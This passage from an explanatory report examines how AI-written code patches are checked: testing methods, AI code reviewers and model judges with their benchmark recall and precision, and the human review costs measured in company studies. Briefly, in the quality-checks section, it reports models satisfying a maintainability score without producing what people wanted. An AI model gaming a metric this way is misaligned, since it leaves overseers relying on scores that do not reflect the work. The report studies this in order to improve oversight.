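1. Find or write a second program that should give the same answers.
2. Run both programs on many inputs.
3. Investigate every disagreement.

For the page-count function, the second program could place items on pages one at a time and count the pages. It would be slow, but hard to get wrong. For 1 to 99 items at 10 per page, its count differs from `n // size + 1` at every multiple of 10, so the fault shows up nine times. The counts also differ when there are no items, but either could be right in that case.

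The method works best with a trusted second program. The port of Bun had one, but a new feature usually doesn't. If an agent writes both versions, they may share a mistake.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool looks for an input that breaks it. The best-known early tool was QuickCheck, from 2000, and Python programmers mostly use Hypothesis. The steps are:

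1. Write the rule as code.
2. Let the tool generate inputs, 100 by default in Hypothesis, and check the rule on each.
3. If the rule fails, let the tool look for the simplest input that still breaks it.

For the page count, one possible rule is that every item must fit on the pages. The faulty formula always gives enough pages, so it would pass any number of tests of this rule. Another rule is that the last page must contain at least one item, which means that `(pages - 1) * size` must be less than `n`. With 30 items at 10 per page, the formula gives four pages, and the test fails because 3 × 10 is not less than 30. The tool would then probably simplify the example to one item at one per page, for which the formula gives two pages.

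So the method exposes the fault if the tester thinks to forbid empty pages. That is easier than thinking of the number 30, but the tester still has to consider what could go wrong.

Agents have become good at writing tests that find bugs when the rules the code should follow are written down. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), agents read the documentation of 40 Python libraries and wrote property-based tests to find planted bugs that the libraries' own tests had missed. The best agent found 83% of them. All the models and prompts together reliably found 99.5%, so different models tend to miss different bugs.

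Results are less reliable when an agent has to work out the rules itself. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) introduced an agent that infers them from a project's code and comments. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) says the agent's creators ran it on 100 Python packages and got 984 reports of likely bugs. They reviewed 50 of the more promising reports and found that 28 described real bugs. That is useful for finding bugs in widely used software, but a project that automatically rejected patches because of such reports would often do so wrongly.

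### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes the classic procedure:

1. Make many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change, such as a plus turned into a minus. Each copy is a mutant.
2. Run the test suite on every mutant.
3. Work out the mutation score, the share of mutants that fail at least one test.
4. Look at the survivors, and add tests to catch the ones that are faulty.

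The simplest mutations of the faulty page-count function don't reveal its bug. Changing `+ 1` to `- 1` or `+ 2` gives wrong answers for 25 items, so the developer's two tests catch both mutants and the suite gets a perfect mutation score.

Changing `n` to `n - 1` produces the mutant `(n - 1) // size + 1`, which passes both tests and happens to be correct. To tell it apart from the original, a tester has to try a number like 30, for which the mutant gives three pages and the original gives four. A tester who thinks about which answer is right will discover the bug, but one who assumes that the original is right will write a test that expects four, and that test will fail when someone fixes the bug.

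A mutant that survives even a strong test suite may be valid code or may contain a well-hidden bug (*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, 2026), so somebody has to decide which it is.

Mutation is much more powerful if the tester starts from a program known to be right. Removing the `- 1` from the repaired formula, `(n + size - 1) // size`, produces `(n + size) // size`, which always gives the same answers as the faulty function. This version passes the two original tests, so the tester knows to add a test with 30 items, and the repaired formula supplies the expected answer, three. *SWE-ABS* uses golden patches in much this way, but a maintainer reviewing a new pull request doesn't have one to start from.

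Companies long found mutation testing hard to use, and language models have made it more practical. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes realistic faults related to a particular concern, along with tests to catch them, but an engineer still has to identify and describe that concern first.

### Automatic checks on quality

Reviewers also complain about code that works but is hard to maintain. Static analysers can count some signs of this, such as overlong functions, so a project could in principle have an agent revise its code until the count is low enough.

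Kadam's October 2026 review of 628 studies gives reasons to doubt that this works well. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than the one they targeted. Many also let the new technique call the model several times while the baseline got one attempt. Kadam therefore reran ten techniques on four models and compared them with best-of-n sampling, using equal numbers of calls. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several solutions and a program picks one, in this case largely by each solution's analyser results.

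On measures that played no part in choosing the solution, best-of-n did at least as well as each of the other techniques (asking for quality, planning first, self-revision and adding an AI reviewer) in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Much of the improvement reported for these techniques therefore seems to come from having more attempts. But on two of the four models, fewer of the chosen solutions passed the hidden tests when there were more samples, much as Stroebl and colleagues would predict.

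Feeding the analyser's reports back to the model reduced the number of reported issues more than best-of-n did. But a language model judge rated the resulting code lower, whichever model had written it. This feedback also lowered correctness by up to ten points on EvalPlus's version of HumanEval, though no technique clearly affected correctness on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained.

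Kadam then compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on one model, Gemma 4 31B. One technique was clearly better at its main goal, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were worse. Stronger models might respond differently, but the results suggest that a model can satisfy a maintainability score, like a thin test suite, without doing what people wanted.

### Which review findings can become tests

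By the earlier rough estimate, METR's maintainers rejected 62 of every 100 passing patches, and about 20 of those 62 gave wrong results. If better tests had caught those 20 and no others, the maintainers would have reviewed 80 patches and accepted 38. Adjusted for inconsistent reviewers, the rejection rate would fall from 44% to about 30%. Perfect tests of behaviour would therefore help a lot, but maintainers would still reject many of the patches that passed.

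In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn 1,313 review comments from open-source pull requests into tests. A language model judged that 595 of the comments raised a specific problem that a test could check, and it wrote tests for 481 of them. Each test had to fail on the code as submitted and pass on the version that followed the review. The researchers kept 234 tests, for comments that a coding agent could act on successfully. Only 42 of these tests run the code, while the other 192 inspect its text, for example to see whether a certain name appears.

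Many of the discarded comments were questions or thanks, so these numbers don't show that most findings are untestable. The model also sometimes wrote a text check where it could have run the code. In one pull request, a reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and suggested the type `TextField`, which has no such limit. The test only checks for the word `TextField`. Saving a very long value would have been a better test, because it would also pass if the limit were removed another way.

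Boundary cases are the easiest to turn into tests. In another of the pull requests, a reviewer of a Telegram library noticed that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash if it received `[1]`, a list whose only item wasn't a list. The test passes it `[1]` and expects `False`. Regressions are also good candidates, because the old program already gives the right answers, and many projects could catch more of them by running all the tests they have. Any behaviour that the issue or the documentation states clearly is a good candidate too.

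Scope is harder to test. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks could list the files a patch was allowed to change, but they had already seen a good solution. A general limit on patch size would catch some sprawling patches but also reject large changes that are necessary. The PatchDiff study suggests that extra behaviour is a useful warning sign. In the sample of 77 patches that behaved differently from the golden patch, the cause was an extra change by the agent in 21 cases and a missing change in only 4. Extra changes caused 8 of the 22 definite failures. A tool can point out extra behaviour, but somebody who knows the project has to decide whether it is wanted.

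A test can enforce a design decision only after someone has made it. Once jsonschema's maintainer had decided that every warning should go through one function, a simple text search could find the lines that bypassed it. But no number of tests for individual queries would have shown DataFusion's maintainers that their query planner needed a different design.

Intent is the hardest thing to test. Copilot's agent made the .NET library reject search patterns that the library was designed to accept. More tests of the requested behaviour wouldn't have prevented this, because the issue itself asked for the wrong behaviour.

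## Whether AI reviewers can replace human ones

A language model can read the issue, the patch and the rest of the project, so it might notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. If it did this as well as a maintainer, projects could merge many more patches without a person reading them.

### What an AI reviewer sees

The simplest AI reviewer gets one prompt containing the diff (the lines that a patch adds and removes) and replies with comments. From the diff of the page-count patch, it can tell that the `+ 1` is wrong, but not that another part of the shop treats the result as a page number counted from zero, because the patch didn't touch that code.

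Newer reviewers are agents that can search for such code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes a system with four of them. Each gets instructions, the diff and tools. When an agent requests a file, a program adds the file's contents to the conversation. The agent can keep making such requests until it gives its final answer or reaches a limit. The agents can read the whole project before and after the change, but they may report only problems that the patch introduced or exposed. A fifth agent then tries to fix everything they reported.

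Other systems, called model judges, give a verdict on the whole patch. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 42 studies of such judges in software engineering. A judge gets something to evaluate, criteria, and sometimes a reference, such as the golden patch. The criteria can be general, or they can form a rubric, which lists what a correct patch for one issue must do. References and rubrics make judging easier, but somebody has to work out the right solution first, so they are more useful for grading a benchmark than for reviewing a new pull request.

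### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of the faults that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's complaints that are right. In the earlier example, 65 patches passed their tests and 15 of them were defective. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 20 of the 65:

| | Defective | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 42 |

Its recall is 12 out of 15 (80%), and its precision is 12 out of 20 (60%). Either number alone is easy to inflate. A reviewer that flags all 65 patches has a recall of 100%, and one that flags a single obviously broken patch has a precision of 100%.

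Precision also depends on who wrote the code. In the same example, the better agent has 90 correct and 3 defective patches that pass the tests. If the reviewer still catches 80% of the defective patches and wrongly flags 16% of the correct ones, it will flag about 2 defective patches and 14 correct ones. Its precision falls to about 14%, even though it is as good at reviewing as before.

Recall is easier to measure, because researchers can take a patch with a known bug and check whether the reviewer finds it. Usually another language model compares the reviewer's comments with a description of the bug. Precision is harder to measure, because a comment about something else might be a false alarm or might point to a real bug that nobody had noticed.

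### From planted bugs to real pull requests

OpenAI's CriticGPT, the subject of *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, was an early attempt to train a model to review code. It received a question and an answer, and wrote comments attached to quotations from the answer. To test it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the altered code. They separately recorded whether a critique was comprehensive and whether it contained imaginary bugs or nitpicks. A critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one that makes two correct but trivial points, and a single score would not show this.

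Later benchmarks use whole pull requests from real projects. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 from 65 projects and treats the human reviewers' comments as the right answers. Eight models reviewed a sample of 100, with one reply per pull request and no tools. Given the diff and a short summary, they raised 21% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Between 19% and 42% of each model's comments were factually wrong or referred to code it hadn't seen.

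This was a harsh test. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were already old. If a model found a real problem that the human reviewers had missed, it didn't count towards the model's recall. A second person reviewing the same patches wouldn't have raised all the same points either, but Kumar didn't measure how many they would have raised.

All eight models did worse when the prompt also included parts of the surrounding code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on problems that depended on unchanged code in the same file fell by more than half. Yet in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's AI reviewer, Trębacz (2025) reports that the reviewer works much better with access to the whole repository than with the diff alone. A likely explanation is that the models Kumar tested got a fixed selection of extracts, while an agent can look up the code it needs.

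### Results with newer models

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could both write and review code with little or no human supervision. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug got through review and somebody fixed it later.

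The agent gets the project, the patch and its description, with no hint that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of the first five describes the known bug. These are the results for four of the models:

| Reviewer | Bugs that people caught | Bugs that people missed | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
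| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |

Average recall over the two kinds of bug rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, which was released five months later. An Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Some of that improvement comes with longer lists of findings. If we count only the first finding in each review, the average rises from 36% to 42%, a gain of 6 points instead of 24. Opus 5 may simply report suspected bugs that Opus 4.6 would have left out. That is worthwhile if most of the extra findings are real, but we can't tell whether they are because CRBugBench doesn't measure precision.

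*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports much lower recall. The benchmark has 174 pull requests that introduced bugs later used in SWE-bench Verified, and the best systems found only about a third of the bugs, probably mainly because the models were older or smaller. GPT-5 mini was tested in both studies and found about 34% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33% of the bugs that people had missed in CRBugBench. The two benchmarks therefore seem about equally hard, and it would be a mistake to quote one third as the limit of current AI reviewers.

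### Comparisons with people

Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers alone catch 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench, and that humans and Opus 5 together catch 82.1%. The 50% follows from how they built the benchmark, since they chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the missed bugs, which adds 32.1 percentage points to the combined figure. The even split isn't arbitrary, because they found roughly equal numbers of the two kinds while collecting data. But no benchmark of this sort can include bugs that nobody has found yet.

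Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, found 53.6% of the bugs behind 1,000 recent fixes when using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its developers suggest that this is in some sense better than human reviewers, who had missed every one of those bugs. Finding so many old bugs is impressive, but a sample made up entirely of bugs that people missed can't show who is better overall. People would score 100% on a sample of bugs that they had caught and Sashiko had missed.

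The kind of bug also matters. After adjusting for other differences, CRBugBench's human reviewers were better than the agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. The agents had about half the odds of finding a bug when the patch was itself a bug fix, perhaps because they mainly checked whether the fix worked. This is a weakness for reviewing AI-written code, since many of the patches people want agents to write are bug fixes.

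The agents were much better at finding bugs that were visible in the diff. On another 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company, their performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, and many of the rest required knowledge of the project. The difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop. The agents' lack of project knowledge may also account for much of the remainder, though the private projects differed in other ways.

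We can use these results to estimate how much an AI reviewer would have helped METR's maintainers. By the earlier rough estimate, the maintainers rejected 62 of every 100 passing patches, and 20 of those 62 gave wrong results. An AI reviewer that caught 64% of the 20 would have removed about 13 bad patches before the maintainers saw them. The maintainers would still have rejected 49 of the other 87. An AI reviewer might also have noticed problems of style or duplication in some of those 49, but CRBugBench leaves out style, so we can't use it to estimate how many.

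### Faults that every model misses

A project can use several AI reviewers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The best evidence on this comes from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 real changes that introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. An agent gets credit only if it explains the cause of the flaw.

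In one task, a change to the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime made a function expect one kind of table number, while unchanged code still passed it another. The program could read the wrong table as a result. An agent would get credit for connecting the two pieces of code, but not for commenting on the same line with a general warning about checking bounds.

Eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The top four, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each found about three-quarters. If their misses were independent, all four would miss about one flaw in 256, or roughly one in the whole benchmark. But all eight models missed the same 23 flaws, so their misses are strongly related.

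This doesn't prove that the models share peculiar blind spots, because some flaws are hard for everybody to catch, and human reviewers had also let all 265 through. Whatever the reason, a team can't calculate the chance that several reviewers will all miss a flaw by multiplying their individual miss rates.

The models still complemented one another. Together they found 242 flaws, or 91%, compared with 78% for the best one. Running the best model eight times might also have found extra flaws, so the whole gain can't be credited to variety. Using eight models also means that someone has to read eight reports. In CRBugBench, using several agents improved recall by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while a prompt that encouraged one agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% at 10% extra cost. Better instructions seem worth trying before using several reviewers.

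In 68% of the misses in SecPRBench, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained the flaw incorrectly. Such a report might still help a person who investigates the file. It is more dangerous if another agent acts on it, because that agent may fix the imaginary problem and leave the real one. Agents also often gave nearly the same warning about a version where the flaw had already been fixed.

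### Whether a model should review its own code

A model may approve its own mistakes for two reasons. First, if it reviews a patch in the same conversation where it wrote the patch, its earlier reasoning is still in its context. A fresh conversation avoids this, and Sumner used this approach when porting Bun by showing the AI reviewers only the changes. Second, a fresh copy of the model still has the same training. If the model writes code that wrongly assumes `requests.get` raises an error for a missing page, the copy reviewing that code could make the same mistake.

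None of the benchmarks above tests how much this matters. CRBugBench, CR-Bench-v2 and SecPRBench use changes from the projects' own histories, many of them written before coding agents existed. Researchers could test it by having two models write patches and then having each model review both sets. If model A finds 60% of the faults in its own patches and 70% of those in model B's, B's faults may just be easier to find. But if B finds 70% of the faults in A's patches and 60% in its own, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results, because each model does worse on its own work.

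Some organisations already use AI reviewers, though the question isn't settled. At OpenAI, the same Codex model writes and reviews code, according to Trębacz. Using another company's model as the reviewer is a sensible precaution if it costs about the same, but a weaker model could easily miss more faults than the switch helps catch.

Switching to a different model also doesn't supply missing context. Copilot's agent followed the issue when it changed the .NET library's search patterns, so another company's model reviewing the patch against that issue would probably have approved it. In CRBugBench, agents sometimes missed bugs because they relied on a misleading pull request description or code comment.

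### Asking for a failing test

An AI reviewer can make its complaints easier to check by attaching a failing test. If it only comments that "the last page may be wrong", a person has to investigate, whereas a test showing that 30 items give four pages takes seconds to run.

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could find faults in model-written code. It used 173 faulty programs that models had written for programming-contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. A model first had to decide whether the program was faulty. If it thought so, it had to provide a test, consisting of a valid input and the right output, that the faulty program failed and a correct one passed.

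On average, the models recognised 71% of the programs as faulty, but they both recognised the fault and provided a working test for only 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 did both most often, for 75% of the programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 80% of the faulty programs but gave a working test for only 48%.

The 71% measures recall. Every program in the set was faulty, so a model that always answered "faulty" would have scored 100%. Requiring a test helps guard against that kind of guessing, but it would also discard some correct answers.

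The models struggled mainly to find an input that exposed the fault. When they were told that a program was faulty and found such an input, they also gave the correct output for it about 96% of the time. However, contest problems specify the correct answer completely, and issues in ordinary projects often don't.

Bad tests also did harm. Models repaired programs successfully 58.6% of the time on average without a test, and 51.8% of the time when they wrote their own test first. But the tests helped some models, and when a self-written test exposed the fault, repair worked about as well as without a test. An agent that treats every reviewer's complaint as correct can therefore make good code worse.

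### Judging whole patches

Two studies from large companies compared a model judge's verdicts with engineers' verdicts. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied patches for bugs reported by Google's sanitizers, which are tools that detect problems such as memory errors while a program runs. The judge rejected 219 of the 504 patches that passed the tests reproducing the bugs.

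Most of the rejections (60.6%) were for breaking a requirement in the rubric, which could concern style or design as well as correctness. Another 26.6% were for failing to address the bug's root cause. Some rejections were mistaken. In five cases, the judge cited compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed their tests.

To measure its accuracy, three engineers labelled 115 of the patches and discussed their disagreements until they reached a verdict on each. They considered 71 bad and 44 good. Shi and colleagues also varied what they gave the judge:

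| The judge's guide | Bad patches rejected, of 71 | Good patches rejected, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric drafted by a model and corrected by people | 49 | 3 |
| The same rubric before correction | 52 | 15 |
| Reference patch only | 42 | 7 |

People changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting things. (These counts are calculated from the published rates.) The corrections mattered mainly because the drafts required too much, including details that a good patch could do without.

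With the corrected rubric, the judge was right in 49 of 52 rejections but wrong in 22 of 63 approvals. If it was equally accurate on all 504 patches, about 13 of its 219 rejections and about 100 of its 285 approvals were wrong, so there were probably more than 219 bad patches.

The engineers weren't reliable by themselves either. In a preliminary study, three of them wrote their own criteria for the same bugs and often disagreed about which patches were valid. Even with the corrected rubrics, they were initially unanimous on only 81 of the 115 patches. The judge approved 22 bad patches, and the engineers had initially disagreed on 14 of them. Some of the judge's errors may therefore reflect unclear requirements.

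*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge a harder task, with no rubric or reference for the particular bug. An agent at Meta wrote patches for failing tests, and engineers considered 57 of 244 acceptable. The judge, a fairly small model, was given ten examples each of acceptable and unacceptable patches. It rejected 83 patches, 72 of them correctly, but approved 115 of the 187 unacceptable ones. Its approval was weak evidence that a patch was acceptable, since 29% of the patches it approved were acceptable, compared with 23% of all the patches.

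Both judges look better at rejecting patches than at approving them, partly because most of the patches were bad. If 90 out of 100 patches were good, Google's judge would reject about seven bad patches and six good ones, while Meta's would reject about four bad and 17 good. Filtering patches with such a judge could therefore save time when the coding agent is weak but waste time when it is strong.

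Meta then used its agent on real test failures for three months. Every patch it sent to engineers had passed the tests and the judge, and the engineers merged 25.5% of them. Some of the others were unnecessary because somebody had already fixed the test, and a fifth never received a review. Still, the judge's approval was not enough to get a patch merged. Both judges used models that are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, especially at noticing bugs.

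### AI reviewers in everyday use

At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every internal pull request, and Trębacz reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. Developers change their code after 52.7% of its comments, according to ZenML's *deploying agentic code review at scale with gpt 5 codex*. They presumably wouldn't do this so often if most of the comments were false alarms.

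Developers can like an AI reviewer's comments even when it misses most of the bugs, because they can judge only the comments they see. In CR-Bench-v2, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help people but not decide what to merge, though they based this on models weaker than the current ones.

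An AI reviewer can also direct people's attention to the wrong places. Yang and colleagues' paper on CRBugBench cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The 82.1% for people and Opus 5 together is correct only if people still catch everything they catch now. If they read less carefully because an AI has already reviewed the patch, the real figure will be lower. Trębacz also warns that developers may come to rely too heavily on the AI reviewer.

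Meta lets an automated system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approve some code changes. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that the system reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000, with one-fiftieth as many production incidents per change as human-reviewed code. Because RADAR takes a change's risk into account, the changes it merged were probably much safer to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that it reviews fifty times better than people. The results do suggest that a company can merge many low-risk changes without a human reviewer, if it can identify them.

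## What checking costs and what that means for oversight

Meta's RADAR saves reviewers time by merging low-risk changes without human review. Where people still read every patch, review can take up much of the time the agent saves, because they have to read the bad patches as well as the good ones.

### A simple cost model

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer can write a patch by hand in 60 minutes or review an agent's version in 15. If the agent's patch isn't good enough, the developer throws it away and writes one by hand after all. If a is the share of the agent's patches that the developer accepts, the average cost in minutes is

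15 + 60(1 − a)

If a developer takes 60 minutes to write a patch and 15 to review an agent's, and rewrites rejected patches by hand, an acceptance rate of 50% brings the average to 45 minutes per patch, a saving of 15 minutes. The saving disappears at 25%, which is the review time divided by the writing time. Agents therefore help least with changes that are quick to write but slow to check. If a patch takes 10 minutes to write and 8 to review, the developer has to accept 80% of the agent's patches to break even.

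Defects that get through review can reverse the result. Suppose each task given to the agent carries an extra 5% chance of such a defect, which takes ten hours to repair. That adds an average of 30 minutes per task (5% of 600 minutes). The total rises from 45 minutes to 75, so writing the patch by hand is faster.

A small change reverses the result again. METR estimated that fixing the passing patches in its smaller study would take about a third as long as writing one had taken. If the developer fixes each rejected patch in 20 minutes instead of starting again, the total is 55 minutes, and the agent is slightly ahead. The 5% also has to be the extra risk compared with human-written code, which has escaped defects too.

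Few teams know how much time they lose to an average escaped defect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests calculating the break-even loss, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra share of tasks with an escaped defect. In the original example, this is 15 minutes divided by 0.05, or five hours. Using the agent therefore makes sense for a team that thinks it loses an hour to a typical escaped defect, but not for one that thinks it loses two days.

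### How long a reviewer should keep looking

The example assumed a 15-minute review, but a reviewer can stop earlier or look longer. Lijo models this with a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If a patch has a defect, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance that they still haven't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ).

In Lijo's illustrative values, κ is 5 minutes, and a defect takes 10 minutes to deal with if review finds it and 600 if it escapes. Finding a defect therefore saves 590 minutes. If 23% of passing patches are defective, as in the earlier example, the first minute of checking saves about 27 minutes on average (23% × 590 ÷ 5). Each further minute saves less, because the reviewer is more likely to have already found any defect. After about 16.5 minutes, the chance that an undiscovered defect remains is 0.85%, and the reviewer should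 stop because another minute of checking would save only a minute.

The same calculation with other values gives these checking times:

| Cost of an escaped defect | If 23% of patches are defective | If 3% are defective |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 min | 0 min |
| 10 hours | 16.5 min | 6 min |
| 100 hours | 28 min | 18 min |

In the middle row, the better agent saves the reviewer about ten minutes per patch, but the share of patches with an escaped defect is 0.85% with either agent because the reviewer stops at the same level of remaining risk. So a better agent makes the work faster but no more reliable, at least until its patches are good enough to need no checking.

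A reviewer who trusts the agent too much saves time on review but loses the team more time on later repairs. Suppose the reviewer thinks only 2.3% of the patches are defective when the true figure is 23%. The reviewer will check each patch for about 5 minutes and save 12 minutes per patch, partly because some repairs never happen. But 8.5% of the patches will now have an escaped defect, and the extra repairs will add 46 minutes per patch. The team loses about 34 minutes per patch overall, and a manager who looks only at review times won't see this loss.

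Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written business briefs. When the reviewer was given an error rate one-tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This supports the prediction about misplaced trust, but the test covered only one model and a task much simpler than code review.

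The model probably overestimates reviewers. In it, a reviewer who keeps looking eventually finds any defect, but participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues sometimes saw the evidence of a fault and misread it. If a reviewer can't recognize some faults, more time won't help that reviewer find them.

### What METR's productivity trials measured

The best-known measurement of whether AI saves developers time is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

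The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the developers clearly misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the times. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way, and AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

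METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many of them were using coding agents, and the design no longer worked well. METR (2026) explained in February that some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

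In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were the ones AI would have helped most. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off other developers. I conclude only that the 2025 slowdown no longer describes developers who use agents.

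Even a perfect version of this trial wouldn't settle how much work oversight takes, because it would measure time but not the quality or thoroughness of the work. Some participants told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions.

### Review times at 655 companies

Companies' own records show more of what happens after somebody writes the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover a change from the first lines of code through review to the closing of the task in Jira, a program many companies use to manage their work.

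Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compare how each firm changed after adoption with how firms that hadn't yet adopted the tools changed over the same period. This works if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. They argue that the groups would have, because when a firm adopted the tools often depended on things like how long its legal and security checks took.

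In the August 2026 version, firms that adopted coding agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Finished tasks rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%.

The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main estimates for firms that adopted agents:

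| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Work spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Work spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The 13.7% is slightly above the August version's upper bound. Agents may have improved during the five extra months, or the estimates may be unstable, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. In both versions, much more code leads to only a little more finished work, which Chen and Stratton attribute to a bottleneck in review.

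Reviewers' total work rose by an estimated 43%, less than the waiting times suggest. If they had spent 56% longer on each of 36% more pull requests, their work would have more than doubled. Patches presumably spend much of the delay in a queue or with their authors.

Woodruff had recently argued that most teams approve AI-written code without really reading it, but now says the study shows this was wrong. Reviews became slower and produced more comments, while bug reports stayed level. Woodruff thinks the bottleneck exists because reviewers are catching faults and sending the code back. Lijo's well-informed reviewer would behave in roughly the same way, checking worse code for longer and letting about as much through as before. But the gap between pull requests and finished tasks could also have more ordinary causes. Developers may be splitting the same task into more pull requests, or using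 agents for small improvements that nobody had listed as a task.

Woodruff mentions two reasons to be careful about the bug reports. A firm that pays to track its engineers' work is probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports is a poor measure of serious failures. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Faros AI, another company that collects such data, found that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, had 9% more bugs, and had 91% longer review times. But those teams also completed 21% more tasks, so if Faros AI counted bugs and tasks in the same way, they had about 10% fewer bugs per task.

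Outside companies, too, AI tools increase the amount of code written more than the amount released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates, from data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, that three generations of AI tools together increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but releases by only 30%. Review is one of several steps between a commit and a release, so these figures can't show how much of the gap is due to review.

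### What teams report

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that people in the industry also see review as the constraint. Of its 377 respondents in the US and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey. CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe their reviewers can't keep up. Because its reviewer is separate from the agents that write the code, it also benefits if companies worry about the finding in Kerner's headline, that 47% rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote.

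The answers about review speed do at least agree with Chen and Stratton's data, with 38% of respondents reporting slower reviews and 25% reporting faster ones. AI review hasn't replaced human review in most of these organisations, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. It is less clear how thorough these manual reviews are, because 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

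Only 22% said their organisation tracks escaped defects, while 30% said it tracks how much AI it uses. Without a count of escaped defects, a company can't tell whether the 45-minute or the 75-minute version of the cost model applies to its agents.

### How Apache DataFusion coped

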